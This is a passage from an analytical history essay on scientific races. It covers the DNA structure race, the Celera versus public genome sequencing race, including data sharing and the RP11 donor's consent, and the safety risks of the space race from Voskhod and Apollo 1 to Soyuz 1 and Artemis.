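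Those estimates come from people who already knew the answer, and base pairing looks easier in hindsight than it was. Chargaff told Pauling about his ratios in 1947, and Pauling ignored them. Franklin was also about to give up DNA. She moved to Birkbeck College in mid-March to work on other things, so Wilkins might have had to finish working out the structure.

Pauling could have found the structure too. Klug doubts it because even Pauling needed data. But by April 17, Alexander Rich, who worked in Pauling's laboratory, had an X-ray photograph as good as those from King's. CSHL Archives' *DNA Letters, 1951-1953* (2013) summarises a letter in which Delbrück mentioned the photograph. Pauling had also begun to measure the components of DNA properly.

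With three capable people so close to the answer, the last month of racing probably brought the structure forward by some months, and it is hard to argue for more than a year or two. That gain was small compared with the time it took to confirm the result. Wilkins and his colleagues spent about seven years testing the model against better X-ray data, and Klug dates the formal proof to 1979.

Cooperation might have saved more time. Franklin had reported the crucial symmetry in her talk in November 1951, but Watson did not understand it and Crick was not there. Crick, the one person who saw what it meant, did not learn of it until fifteen months later. Wilkins had wanted the two laboratories to keep exchanging ideas after the failed model, but their superiors decided against it.

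Some delays came from care rather than haste, however. Franklin lost months because she spent much of 1952 on the A form, which gave sharper data, and because a misleading specimen made her doubt that this form was a helix.

### Watson's fellowship

The only attempt to use money as leverage during the race was meant to stop Watson from moving to Cambridge. In 1951 he held a $3,000-a-year fellowship from the US National Research Council to study biochemistry in Copenhagen, but the subject bored him. According to the Simons Foundation's *James D. Watson* (2013), he hid this when he applied to renew the fellowship, and planned to ask for a transfer once he had the money. He then moved to Cambridge without permission.

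The fellowship board told Watson to go back to Copenhagen. He stayed where he was, and in November he apologised for ignoring the request. Accounts differ about what the board did next. According to the Cold Spring Harbor archive, it approved the move in January 1952. According to the Simons Foundation, approval seemed likely in January but had fallen through by March, and Watson's former supervisor, Salvador Luria, had to use his influence to help him. In *Going to Caltech and working on RNA*, an interview recorded more than fifty years later, Watson remembered losing four months' salary, which at $3,000 a year would have been $1,000.

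Delbrück then arranged the polio charity's two-year fellowship, with the second year to be spent at Caltech. Watson therefore expected to leave Cambridge in September 1953, which gave him an informal deadline, but the structure was finished six months before then.

The penalty does not seem to have slowed the race. Watson wanted to be in Cambridge more than he wanted the salary, and he had friends who could find him another funder. Bragg had already taken him off DNA by the time the board decided, so even an interruption would have delayed work on the structure very little. But if Watson had obeyed the order to return to Copenhagen, his partnership with Crick would have ended within weeks of starting.

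## Did Celera's challenge speed up the human genome, and at what cost in quality?

Celera's challenge led the public Human Genome Project to release a rough draft in 2000, and may have brought the finished sequence forward by up to two years. Most of the loss in quality was temporary, because the public laboratories went back and finished the draft. They also took most of the DNA from one man, whose consent form had led him to expect to contribute much less, and they never reversed that shortcut.

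### Two ways to read a genome

The human genome is about three billion bases long, but the machines of the 1990s could read only about 550 at a time. Scientists therefore used shotgun sequencing. They made many copies of a piece of DNA, broke them at random, read the fragments and had a computer look for overlaps. If the end of one fragment matched the beginning of another, the two probably belonged together. The computer joined overlapping fragments into unbroken stretches called contigs, with gaps where no fragment covered the DNA.

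Assembling the fragments is hard because much of the genome consists of nearly identical sequences repeated in many places, so two fragments can overlap perfectly even though they come from different chromosomes.

The public project dealt with repeats by working on one small region at a time. Its scientists cut a donor's DNA into pieces of 100,000 to 200,000 bases and put each piece into a bacterium, which copied it as it multiplied. Mappers used known landmarks to work out where each of these copied pieces, or clones, belonged, and chose a set that overlapped along the chromosomes. A laboratory then shotgunned each clone separately and merged the results with those for the neighbouring clones. In WHYY's radio history of the race, *25 years later* (2025), Francis Collins, who led the American side of the project, compared this to shredding *War and Peace* one page at a time.

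Celera used a method called whole-genome shotgun sequencing. It broke the entire genome into pieces of about 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 bases and read both ends of each piece. Because the two ends of a 10,000-base piece must lie about 10,000 bases apart in the genome, a computer could use these "mate pairs" to order contigs (continuous sequences assembled from overlapping reads), even across a gap or a repeat. An ordered set of contigs is called a scaffold. Celera could start sequencing without a map of the genome, but it later needed one to place each scaffold on the chromosomes.

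Skipping the map would save little money, by the estimate of three leaders of the public project. In *On the sequencing of the human genome* (2002), Waterston, Lander and Sulston put mapping and preparing the clones at only a minor part of the total cost. But mapping could delay the sequencing. Lauren Linton, who ran sequencing at the Whitehead Institute, one of the large public centres, told WHYY that her laboratory became so fast that it ran out of mapped pieces to sequence.

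The result of either method depends heavily on coverage, the average number of fragments that include each base. If N random fragments give coverage c, and the computer needs an overlap of 40 bases to join two of them, the standard formula predicts about N × e^(−0.93c) gaps. Venter assumed tenfold coverage when he forecast that Celera would end up with fewer than 5,000 contigs. That coverage would take about 53 million fragments, for which the formula predicts 4,800 gaps. Celera stopped at 5.1-fold coverage, with 27 million fragments, for which the formula predicts about 240,000 gaps, even in a genome without repeats. Mate pairs can link the contigs on either side of such a gap, but they cannot supply the missing bases.

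### How many years did the race save?

When Venter announced his plan in May 1998, the public project was aiming for a complete, accurate sequence by 2005. It had finished only about 6 per cent of the genome by that autumn. It then changed its target dates twice in ten months.

| | Draft sequence | Finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Plan before May 1998 | Not a separate goal | 2005 |
| Plan of September 1998 | End of 2001 | End of 2003 |
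| Plan of March 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 at the latest |
| What happened | Announced June 2000, published February 2001 | April 2003 |

The project finished the sequence two years earlier than it had planned. It produced the draft eighteen months before the first date set for it, although Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Research Goals* gives the difference as one year.

The project's leaders did not credit Celera with any of this. In *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent* (1998), the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which Collins directed, presented the 2003 date as the result of a year and a half of planning, which would have begun more than a year before Venter's announcement. To explain the second change, NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project* cited trial runs in which laboratories had cut the cost of sequencing to between 20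 and 30 cents a base. Collins still maintains that Celera "was not the driving factor at all".

Several of his colleagues remember it differently in Undark's *Haunting the Human Genome Project* (2024), which draws on interviews and more than a hundred emails and other documents from the project's archive. Soon after Venter's announcement, Phil Green, who worked at one of the public centres, wrote of "significant political advantages to getting something out a year earlier" than Venter. Aristides Patrinos, who led the Department of Energy's part of the project, told Undark, "We got pretty panicky that we were going to lose this."

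The emails explain the rush to a draft better than they explain the 2003 completion date, which the project might have met without a rival. The project had set out to read 80 million bases of DNA from all species by 1998 and had read more than three times as many. The Wellcome Trust was already considering a request from the Sanger Centre, the main British laboratory, to go faster, according to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*. But the trust approved more money within days of Celera's launch. Celera therefore probably brought the finished sequence forward by less than two years.

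The draft probably helped biologists more than the earlier finish did, because those looking for a single gene could often use a sequence full of gaps. Under the old plan, some of them would have had their gene just as early, since the laboratories posted data as they went along, but others might have waited until 2005.

### What the draft lacked, and how the project repaired it

To produce a draft quickly, the public laboratories postponed much of the finishing, the slow work of closing gaps and correcting errors. They accepted one error in 100 bases in the draft, compared with a limit of one in 10,000 for finished stretches. They still worked from mapped clones, but in many of them they read each base an average of about five times instead of ten.

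In the spring of 2000 the public project had hundreds of thousands of sequenced fragments and no reliable program for putting them in order. Jim Kent, a doctoral student in Santa Cruz, wrote one in about four weeks. It first ran successfully on June 22, four days before the joint announcement at the White House. By then the project had sequenced about 85 per cent of the genome. In his memoir, *The Common Thread* (2002), John Sulston, who directed the Sanger Centre, calls the announcement dishonest to the extent that both sides had changed their definitions so that they could call the draft complete.

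The versions published in February 2001 were better but still had many gaps. The table compares them with the finished sequence that the public project reported in *Finishing the euchromatic sequence of the human genome* (2004). The percentages refer to euchromatin, the part of the genome that contains almost all the genes.

| | Public draft, 2001 | Celera's main assembly, 2001 | Finished public sequence, 2004 |
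|---|---|---|---|
| Known bases | 2.69 billion | 2.65 billion | 2.85 billion |
| Share of euchromatin | 92% | 91% | About 99% |
| Gaps | About 150,000 | About 170,000 | 341 |

Celera's scientists found further faults in the public draft. In *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*, a 2002 reply to Waterston and his co-authors, Myers, Sutton and colleagues reported a mistake in the order of the pieces every 70,000 bases. They also found 140 million bases of duplicate sequence that the public project should have merged with the rest, compared with 50 million in Celera's version.

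Three years later nearly all the gaps were gone, and the error rate was about one in 100,000 bases, a tenth of what the project's standard allowed. The draft was fairly straightforward to repair because a draft is a normal stage in producing a finished sequence. Each fragment came from a known clone, so a laboratory could go back to that clone and read the missing part.

The repair also required a group that wanted to do it. The public project had promised a finished sequence and still had the money to produce one after the race. Celera stopped sequencing the human genome in 2001 and left its draft unfinished.

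### Did Celera sequence the genome by itself?

Celera's paper, *The Sequence of the Human Genome* (2001), attributed its result to whole-genome shotgun sequencing. But Celera had mixed public data into both of the assemblies it described and published no assembly of its own data alone, so outsiders couldn't tell how well its method had worked.

Waterston and colleagues argued that Celera's assembly relied mainly on the public data. Celera had cut the public contigs into artificial fragments of 550 bases, each overlapping the next by exactly half. These fragments gave twofold coverage and missed no bases, whereas random fragments at the same coverage would miss about 14 per cent. To test how much the even spacing mattered, they cut up the finished sequence of chromosome 22 in several ways and reassembled it by computer. With evenly spaced fragments, half the sequence ended up in contigs of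 at least 421,000 bases, compared with only 11,000 for random fragments at fivefold coverage, about as much as Celera had produced itself. They concluded that Celera had neither tested its method nor produced an independent sequence.

Myers and colleagues replied that chromosome 22 was a poor stand-in for the data Celera had used. It was only 1 per cent of the genome and already finished. Most of the public data came as short, rough contigs of 6,000 to 8,000 bases, in no particular order and with many errors near their ends. To allow for the errors, Celera's program had to accept overlaps that matched by only 94 per cent, which also let in false matches between repeats. They ran the experiment again with these difficulties added one at a time:

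| What the program had to assemble from evenly spaced fragments | Half the sequence was in contigs of at least |
|---|---|
| Chromosome 22 alone, with perfect matches required | 2,488,500 bases |
| Chromosome 22 alone, with 94% matches accepted | 256,000 bases |
| Chromosome 22, mixed with the rest of the public data | 20,400 bases |
| All the public data | 6,800 bases |

This is a good answer to the claim that Celera covertly used a whole assembled genome, but a weaker one to the claim that it depended on public data, because 6,800 bases is about the size of the contigs that went in. Although many of those contigs broke up, much of the public project's local assembly seems to have survived the shredding.

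The long-range order of the pieces came largely from Celera's mate pairs. Half of Celera's sequence lay in scaffolds more than 3.56 million bases long, while half of the public sequence lay in scaffolds shorter than 0.27 million. But Celera used public maps to place its scaffolds on the chromosomes. It also sorted its fragments by public clone before joining them in the assembly it used for all its biological findings. Celera's published genome was therefore a joint product, although the public project had not agreed to a partnership.

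An opinion column, *The slide rule and the calculator* (2001), argued that Celera could have assembled the genome without the public data, and used it only because ignoring it would have been stupid. The Sanger Institute's *Comparison of draft human sequence versions from the public and private domain* concluded instead that pure shotgun sequencing had failed on the human genome. That conclusion was premature, because by 2007 scientists had assembled a good draft of one person's genome from shotgun data alone, as *The Diploid Genome Sequence of an Individual Human* reported. A genomics blogger's retrospective, *Craig Venter Reflections* (2026), describes shotgun as the only way anyone now sequences a genome. However, the 2007 team had 7.5-fold coverage and better software, so its success doesn't show that Celera's 5.1-fold coverage would have been enough in 2000.

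Large duplicated regions were difficult for both sides. When two long stretches of DNA are almost identical, a program may treat them as one and drop the second copy. This is more likely with whole-genome shotgun, because it pools fragments from both places. Myers and colleagues acknowledged that Celera's assembly lacked the interiors of very similar repeats, although they thought the public draft had lost more of the unique sequence, perhaps 10 per cent. Mapped clones did not entirely solve the problem either, and many of the 341 gaps left in 2004 lay in duplicated regions. When Nurk and colleagues (2022) published a complete genome, they noted that the standard reference still contained a false duplication on chromosome 21 and tended to omit sequence. These faults owed more to the technology of the time than to the race, since nobody could read the most repetitive stretches until better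 machines arrived.

### The Bermuda rules

Celera could use the public data because the heads of the largest public laboratories had agreed in Bermuda in 1996 that each laboratory must post its sequence on an open website within 24 hours. The previous American policy had allowed six months. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the agreement, describes how Sulston and Waterston had earlier posted contigs longer than 1,000 bases from the project to sequence a roundworm, without waiting to finish them. The economist Heidi Williams notes in *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (2012) that laboratories that ignored the Bermuda rule could expect it to count against them when they next applied for a grant.

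Venter had offered to release Celera's data every three months. When the public side objected that this was too slow, he replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*. Celera later quietly dropped the quarterly releases, Sulston recalls.

Data therefore flowed only from the public laboratories to Celera, which could download everything they produced and see how fast they were working. They had little idea how far Celera had got. Even after publication, they could not add Celera's sequence to theirs, because Celera's terms forbade redistribution and they were committed to putting everything online.

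The public laboratories kept posting their data every day, even though this helped Celera. They did so partly because their grants depended on it, but also because many of their scientists thought keeping the genome free was more important than beating Venter. They also believed that free access reduced what Celera could own, since Celera could not keep a gene behind a paywall if they had posted it first.

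### What Celera's property rights cost

Celera's 2001 draft contained 1,682 genes, about 6 per cent of the genes now known, that the public project had not yet sequenced. Academics could study them for free, but companies had to pay for access, which cost drug firms between $5 million and $15 million a year, and negotiate a licence for any resulting product. The restrictions on each gene ended once the public project had sequenced it, which everyone expected to happen by 2003.

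Williams used this arrangement to test whether the restrictions held back later research. She first compared Celera's genes with others sequenced in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on how each Celera gene affects a person's traits or health, compared with 2.1 for each of the other genes. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for 3 per cent of the Celera genes and 5.4 per cent of the others.

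Some of this difference arose because the public laboratories had targeted the medically promising genes first, and not because of property rights. When Williams adjusted for the number of papers written about each gene before 2001, the shortfall was about 20 to 30 per cent.

She also ran two tests that did not rely on comparing Celera's genes with more promising ones. In the first, she followed the same genes over time. While Celera controlled a gene, scientists published 0.11 fewer papers a year about it than after the restrictions ended, and they were 8 percentage points less likely to have linked it to any trait.

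In the second, she looked only at Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier scientific interest in a gene did not predict which group it fell into. The later group soon caught up in papers published per year, but in 2008 a smaller share of its genes still had a known link to a trait. The results were consistent with a gene permanently losing a full year of research for each extra year under Celera's control.

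If that is right, we can estimate the total loss by assuming that the first group lost one year each and the second group two. The total is about 2,300 years of research on single genes, or an average of one month for each of the 27,882 genes in the study. If Celera's entry brought the whole genome forward by more than a month, and all genes are equally valuable, the gain was larger than this loss.

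Williams compares what happened with a world in which Celera sequenced the same genes and gave the data away, so she does not judge whether Celera's entry was good overall. Without Celera, companies would probably have had to wait until 2002 or 2003 for these sequences. The loss therefore came from how Celera earned its money rather than from its speed, and a public body could perhaps have avoided it by paying Celera a lump sum for the data.

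### One donor

In March 1997 Pieter de Jong, who made clone libraries for the public project at a cancer institute in Buffalo, advertised for volunteers in the local newspaper. Ten men and ten women gave blood. According to their consent form, the project expected to take no more than 10 per cent of the sequence from any one of them. This limit was partly meant to make donors harder to identify. Undark reported that one anonymous man, known as RP11, supplied about 74 per cent of the 2001 draft. The public project's paper had printed the percentage but did not mention the consent form.

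By September 1998, when the project announced its first new deadline, its leaders were planning to take 60 to 90 per cent of the sequence from a single library. Collins was uneasy about the form. He wrote to colleagues that the word "expect" did not strictly forbid the plan, "but how far can we push this?" In October he joined a conference call with the chairman of the institute's ethics board and, according to another participant's notes, said that a 10 per cent limit would devastate the project's momentum. Days later the board allowed the project to use much more of RP11's DNA and voted against contacting the ten male donors. One of its reasons was that delaying a genome that could benefit so many patients would be unethical.

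Participants disagree about whether haste led the project to rely so heavily on one donor's DNA. Collins and Eric Green, a senior colleague, give a technical reason. Some people have long stretches of DNA that others lack, so it is harder to join sequences from ten people than from one. Waterston accepts this for some regions of the genome but remembers it as a minor consideration. He, Patrinos and de Jong blame the race with Celera, because the other libraries were not ready and the project was unwilling to wait for them.

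The records mostly support Waterston's account. De Jong had not finished his second new library by September 1998. In October a team at Caltech had completed one library and had the DNA for another, but gave up after learning there was no longer much interest. Haste is therefore the best explanation for the 1998 decision. It explains less well why the project stayed with RP11 after the draft, when it had more time. The technical difficulties may have mattered more by then.

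The race did not cause every problem with the donors, since six of the eight libraries listed in the 2001 paper had raised ethical concerns before Celera existed. One came from the body of a 19-year-old whose family had donated it to science but had not specifically agreed to this use, and four came from de Jong himself. The paper nevertheless described the donors as anonymous volunteers chosen by a sort of lottery. Celera did not name its five donors either, and Venter later revealed that he was the main one.

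RP11 probably came to little harm. Someone with a sample of his DNA could have identified him as easily from a tenth of the sequence as from three-quarters, and without a sample, identifying him would be difficult either way. But Paul Appelbaum, an expert on medical ethics at Columbia University, told Undark that scientists damage research when they break promises made in a signed form. The sequence had been finished by the time Undark published its findings, but RP11's DNA still made up more than 70 per cent of the most widely used versions of the reference genome, and the project's leaders had never tried to tell him.

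## Did the space race lead both sides to take greater risks with lives?

Haste in the DNA and genome races put results and promises at risk but was unlikely to kill anyone. In the space race, a launch-pad fire killed three American astronauts and a parachute failure killed a Soviet cosmonaut within three months in 1967. Spaceflight would have been dangerous even without a rival, so the question for each episode is whether engineers working at their own pace would have made the same choices. They almost certainly would not have done so for the Soviet flights Voskhod 1 and Soyuz 1, but the Apollo fire is harder to judge.

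### Two satellites in 1957

Korolev's decision to launch a simple satellite before the more sophisticated one put nobody's life at risk and only delayed the scientific measurements. By late 1956 the larger satellite was behind schedule, and the rocket's engines were performing worse than he had hoped. Siddiqi (2000) recounts in *Challenge to Apollo*, a history of the Soviet programme, that Korolev had also heard about a US Army missile test that September and wrongly took it for a secret attempt to launch a satellite.

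A month after Sputnik 1, Korolev's team launched Sputnik 2 with a dog, Laika, on board and no means of bringing her back. American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air* describes the spacecraft as a hasty combination of a second simple satellite and a capsule built for short rocket flights.

The American Vanguard rocket carried no living thing, but political pressure changed the purpose of its launch. According to NASA's *From Sputnik I to TV-3*, the crew at Cape Canaveral was still struggling to launch an earlier test vehicle when Sputnik went up. The next vehicle, TV-3, would be the first to fly with all three stages working. SpaceNews reported that project director John Hagen had meant it as a test but gave in to pressure to make it the official first launch. The Naval Research Laboratory, which ran Vanguard, and its main contractor both stressed that it was only a test, according to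 the reference publisher EBSCO. But the press treated it as America's first satellite launch. On December 6, 1957, the rocket rose about four feet, fell back and exploded on live television.

Engineers traced the explosion to a loose fuel line, according to Drew Ex Machina's *Vanguard 1 The Little Satellite That Could* (2018). A team working at any pace might have missed it. The builders had warned the public not to expect too much, but that is not the same as advising against the launch. Politicians and the press turned an ordinary test failure into a national humiliation, but they probably did not cause it.

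### Three men in a one-man capsule

Gagarin and the five cosmonauts who followed him each flew alone in a capsule called Vostok. By early 1964 NASA was preparing a two-man spacecraft, Gemini, and Korolev's rival spacecraft, Soyuz, was running late. His engineers therefore adapted Vostok to carry three people and renamed it Voskhod. Voskhod 1 flew on October 12, 1964, five months before the first Gemini crew.

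| | Vostok | Voskhod 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | One | Three |
| Spacesuits | Yes | No, because three men in suits would not fit |
| Escape if the rocket exploded early in the launch | Ejection seat | None |
| Landing | The cosmonaut ejected and came down on his own parachute | The crew stayed inside, with parachutes and a braking rocket |
| If the main braking engine failed | Wait for the orbit to decay | Use a spare engine, because life support would last only a day |

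A factory was developing a small rocket to pull the capsule away from an exploding booster, but the rocket was not ready in time and Korolev went ahead without it. The designers conceded in their plan that saving the crew in the first 25 to 44 seconds would be "difficult", though Siddiqi thinks "impossible" would have been more accurate.

The engineers did test the new landing system. Korolev had no capsule to spare, so he took one from his design bureau's museum, the one in which Gherman Titov had orbited the Earth in 1961. When they dropped it on September 6, the parachute hatch jammed and the capsule smashed to pieces. They put off the launch to work on the fault. According to Zak's chronology in *World's first space crew flies riskiest mission ever!*, a second drop succeeded on October 5, and an uncrewed Voskhod went into orbit the next day. Six days later the crew took off.

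Some of Korolev's engineers had told him that the design was unsafe and that it would be better to wait for Soyuz. One of them, Konstantin Feoktistov, recalled that Korolev won them over by offering one of the three seats to an engineer. They produced sketches within days, and Feoktistov got the seat. The chance to fly made him more willing to accept the danger, even though his own life was at stake.

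Many accounts say Khrushchev telephoned Korolev and ordered him to launch three men. Vasily Mishin, then Korolev's deputy, told this story in 1990. General Nikolai Kamanin, who oversaw the cosmonauts' training, wrote in his diary in February 1964 that Korolev had received the order and was bewildered by it, but did not mention Khrushchev. Khrushchev's son Sergei insisted that the idea was Korolev's. Zak calls the Khrushchev version a popular legend, and Siddiqi does not think the evidence supports it.

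The reasons for the order matter more than who gave it. Kamanin noted that Soyuz would not fly in 1964 and that the Americans might overtake the Soviet Union. Without competition from Gemini, it is hard to see why anyone would have put three men in the Voskhod capsule.

Korolev's bureau followed Voskhod 1 in March 1965 with Voskhod 2, from which Alexei Leonov made the first spacewalk, again ahead of the Americans. The uncrewed test beforehand had not fully succeeded, according to The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, an article mainly about Soyuz 1. Leonov's suit swelled so much that he had to let out some of its air before he could get back in, as Mann recounts in *Voskhod program*. Both crews survived, but Siddiqi estimates that the Voskhod flights set back the rest of the Soviet crewed programme by two years. This delayed Soyuz further and increased the pressure to fly it.

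### The Apollo fire

On January 27, 1967, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee climbed into an Apollo spacecraft in Florida to rehearse a countdown. The rocket held no fuel, so NASA did not class the test as hazardous. But the cabin contained pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above normal air pressure and more than three times the pressure planned for flight. In those conditions even supposedly flameproof materials can burn. The hatch opened inwards and took at least 90 seconds to remove. When a fire broke out, it raised the pressure in the cabin, and nobody could open the hatch.

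The cabin burst about 15 seconds after the crew reported the fire. Rescuers needed about five minutes to open the hatches, and by then all three men had died from breathing toxic gases.

NASA appointed a review board that day. The board never established what started the fire, but thought an electrical arc was the most likely cause. Its *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* called the test conditions "extremely hazardous". The board also found bad wiring, leaking coolant and a great deal of combustible material. Nobody had planned how to get the crew out of a burning cabin, and no fire or medical team was standing by.

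Specialists had known of the danger for years. In a 1964 survey for NASA, the medical researcher Emmanuel Roth warned against combustible materials, according to American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*. But astronauts had used pure oxygen throughout the Mercury and Gemini programmes without a fire, and NASA officials believed they had removed everything that could start one. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences concluded in its January 1968 report, *Apollo 204 Accident*, that this success had led to "overconfidence and complacency".

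People often cite a late-1965 review by General Samuel Phillips, who directed the Apollo programme, when discussing whether schedule pressure contributed to the Apollo 1 fire. Phillips found that North American Aviation, the company building the spacecraft, was so far behind that NASA had to reschedule the whole programme. His review shows that the contractor was late and badly managed, but not that anyone skipped a safety check to catch up. NASA officials testified that his findings had nothing to do with the fire. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy were less sure, since the spacecraft that burned had been on the production line during his visit, but they did not claim that the problems he found had caused the fire.

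Signs of hurry are plainer in the last few months. North American delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering orders unfinished, and then issued 623 more. Technicians in Florida worked on it around the clock, stopping only for Christmas and New Year's Day. On the evening before the test, staff received 209 pages of revised procedures, too late to study them properly. But the review board concluded the revisions did not contribute to the accident.

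The best evidence comes from James Webb, the head of NASA. He told the committee in November 1967 that the redesigned spacecraft included some changes that NASA had known enough to make at the time of the fire, but not "without major change in the whole schedule". His example was the removal of combustible material. (He did not make clear whether NASA had known enough about that before the fire or had learned it afterwards.)

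Kennedy had set the deadline because of the race, and it probably helped to keep a dangerous cabin in use. But the deadline doesn't explain why there was no fire crew nearby, since having one there would have taken almost no time. NASA left out that precaution because nobody thought the test was dangerous, and a slower programme could have made the same mistake.

### Soyuz 1

Six weeks after the fire, Kamanin told Warsaw Radio that unnecessary haste had killed the Americans and that the Soviet Union was not in a hurry. Vladimir Komarov took off in Soyuz 1 six weeks later, on April 23, 1967.

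Soyuz had never completed a successful flight. In November 1966 the first uncrewed spacecraft failed to point itself correctly for re-entry and was lost. In December the second launch ended in an explosion that destroyed the pad. In February 1967 recovery teams retrieved the third spacecraft, which had a hole in its heat shield, from the bottom of a lake.

Most of the designers recommended an ambitious flight with four cosmonauts instead of the obvious next step, another uncrewed test. Komarov would launch alone, and Soyuz 2 would follow a day later with three men. After the ships docked, two of the three would cross to Komarov's ship in spacesuits.

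The Space Review article attributes this decision partly to political pressure. No Soviet crew had flown for two years, while the Americans had flown ten Gemini missions. May Day was close, and the fiftieth anniversary of the Revolution would fall that autumn. At least three senior people objected and lost the vote. On April 14, engineers reported at least 101 anomalies in the two spacecraft. (A popular account, AmericaSpace's *This Devil Ship* (2012), says there were more than 200 design problems and that the political leaders ignored all of them.) Kamanin wrote in his diary that he was not confident but had no weighty enough reason to object.

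In orbit, one of the two solar panels did not open and a sensor for steering the spacecraft failed. Mission control cancelled Soyuz 2. Komarov lined up his spacecraft by hand and correctly fired the engine for re-entry, but the main parachute stuck in its container and the reserve tangled. He hit the ground at about 144 kilometres an hour.

The official investigators concluded that air pressure inside the cabin had squeezed the container and trapped the parachute. According to an unofficial explanation, factory workers had left the inside of the container rough and sticky. Either way, the fault probably affected Soyuz 2 as well, so all four cosmonauts might have died if the mission had gone as planned.

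None of the three test flights could have revealed the fault that the official account describes. Two of the spacecraft never used their parachutes, and the hole in the third had let the pressure equalise. Four drop tests had also failed to reveal the fault. But if the designers had flown one more Soyuz without a crew, its parachute would very likely have jammed and nobody would have been hurt. This makes Soyuz 1 the clearest case of a death caused by racing, even though the objectors had been worried about other parts of the spacecraft.

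Mishin, who took over after Korolev died in 1966, disagreed. He later complained that officials were always shouting at his engineers to hurry, but he denied that this caused any errors, because no supervisor would have approved a system he was not certain of. It is hard to see how supervisors could have been certain after three failures in a row.

Some of the best-known stories about Soyuz 1 are doubtful. SpaceNews recounts the claim in the book *Starman* that Komarov was sure he would die but flew to save the life of his backup, Gagarin. The only source for the book's new claims is a former KGB officer, and most historians of the programme object to them for that reason, according to *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors*. The book also credits Brezhnev with the idea for the docking, but Siddiqi replied that the plan dated from 1965, as Gizmodo's *What Really Happened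 to Cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov* reports.

There is also no evidence that Komarov screamed as he fell. Recordings of the flight show that he was calm until he lost contact during re-entry. After that he could hardly have reached anyone, because his main antennas were on the parachute lines and nobody was within range of his other transmitter.

### Apollo 8

The Americans also gambled in December 1968, when they sent three men into orbit around the Moon on a Saturn V, a rocket that had never carried a crew. NASA's more cautious schedule, published in November 1967, had called for three uncrewed Saturn V flights before the first crew flew on it to practise in Earth orbit. The first uncrewed flight, which was also the first time all the stages flew together, went well. On the second, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently, two engines shut down early and another failed to restart.

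NASA's engineers traced the faults and tested their repairs on the ground, and the agency then dropped the third uncrewed flight. In August, George Low, who managed the Apollo spacecraft, proposed sending the next Saturn V to the Moon with a crew. The lunar module, the landing craft, was late, and waiting for it would have put the 1969 deadline in doubt. American intelligence also thought the Soviet Union might soon send cosmonauts around the Moon. In September an uncrewed Soviet spacecraft carried two tortoises around the Moon and brought them back alive.

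The crew of Apollo 8 depended on a single engine to leave lunar orbit and had no lunar module to serve as a lifeboat, as Apollo 13's did in 1970. The race clearly influenced the decision to send them to the Moon, mostly through the deadline. But unlike the Soviet designers in 1967, NASA waited for a successful flight of the spacecraft, Apollo 7 in October 1968, before giving final approval. NASA had less reason to trust the rocket than the spacecraft, and the crew's safe return does not prove that the risk was sensible.

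### Did publicity make NASA more careful?

A government that races for prestige can lose it through a public disaster as well as through a rival's success. NASA launched its rockets in front of television cameras, so it had good reason to be careful.

After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA did not fly a crew until October 1968, about 20 months later than planned. In the meantime it designed a quick-opening hatch, removed much of the combustible material from the spacecraft and set up a safety office independent of the flight programme. The Senate committee said that missing the 1969 deadline would be regrettable, but it did not criticise the delay. Senators Brooke and Percy added that a landing in the 1970s would not be a political disaster if the extra time made it safer.

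Yet a death could evidently make a secretive government pause too. The Soviet Union waited a year and a half after Komarov's death before it flew another crew, and it tested the parachutes again, with two further failures. Secrecy mattered more before the accident, because hardly anyone outside the programme knew that the spacecraft had failed three times, so no journalist or legislator could ask why a cosmonaut was about to fly in it. After the crash, the official news agency was silent for 12 hours, then announced that Komarov had completed his planned programme and died because the parachute lines had twisted.

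NASA's openness also had limits. The public could see a launch fail, but they couldn't see when a contractor was falling behind, and NASA had not told Congress about Phillips's review. When Senator Walter Mondale asked about it a month after the fire, officials said they knew of no such report, and the committee first got it from an unofficial source. Brooke and Percy feared that these problems might never have become known without a disaster.

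Publicity can also make competitors more secretive. After TV-3 exploded, the Army promised no fanfare before it fired its own satellite rocket, according to Time's *The Death of TV-3*. A Senate investigator then told the general in charge that he would not ask for the launch date.

Secrecy should have made the Soviet programme safer in one respect. The government had announced no date for Soyuz 1, so it could have postponed the flight without public embarrassment. It went ahead because its leaders wanted a triumph in time for the anniversaries.

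### The return to the Moon

The United States and China are now under similar pressure as they compete to land people on the Moon, which China aims to do by 2030. In October 2025 Sean Duffy, then NASA's acting administrator, cited the race with China when he said he would reopen the contract for a lunar lander because SpaceX was behind schedule.

So far, though, NASA has also accepted delays for safety. When its Orion spacecraft returned from an uncrewed flight around the Moon in 2022, pieces of the heat shield had broken away in more than 100 places. NASA's inspector general published photographs of the damage in 2024. After an investigation, NASA decided to keep the heat shield already fitted for the first crew but change the re-entry path. It moved that flight from September 2025 to April 2026. Like the designers of Soyuz, NASA chose to fly a crew after a test had damaged the heat shield,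 but it spent about two years finding out why, and outsiders could criticise the decision before anyone flew.

In February 2026 NASA also changed Artemis III from the program's first Moon landing to a docking test in Earth orbit. This adds a rehearsal before the landing, which NASA still hopes to attempt in 2028. China publishes much less about its setbacks, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether its engineers are allowed the same delays.

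## How much time could money buy in the race to the Moon?

Money bought the United States a great deal of time at the start of the race and much less after that. NASA's budget grew more than fivefold in the three years after Kennedy's speech of May 1961, and NASA could not have built a Moon rocket without that increase. But by late 1962 NASA was growing so fast that its head doubted whether another $400 million would make the landing happen sooner.

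### What each date would cost

Brainerd Holmes, who ran Apollo, seems to have told Kennedy in September 1962 that NASA could land on the Moon sooner with more money. Kennedy asked James Webb, the head of NASA, whether it could land in 1966 instead of 1967. Webb replied in a NASA letter of October 29, 1962, which gave the costs of three landing dates. Two weeks later David Bell, Kennedy's budget director, added a slower option in his *Memorandum for the President*. His figures, in billions of dollars, cover only the lunar landing programme. Each fiscal year began in July of the previous calendar year.

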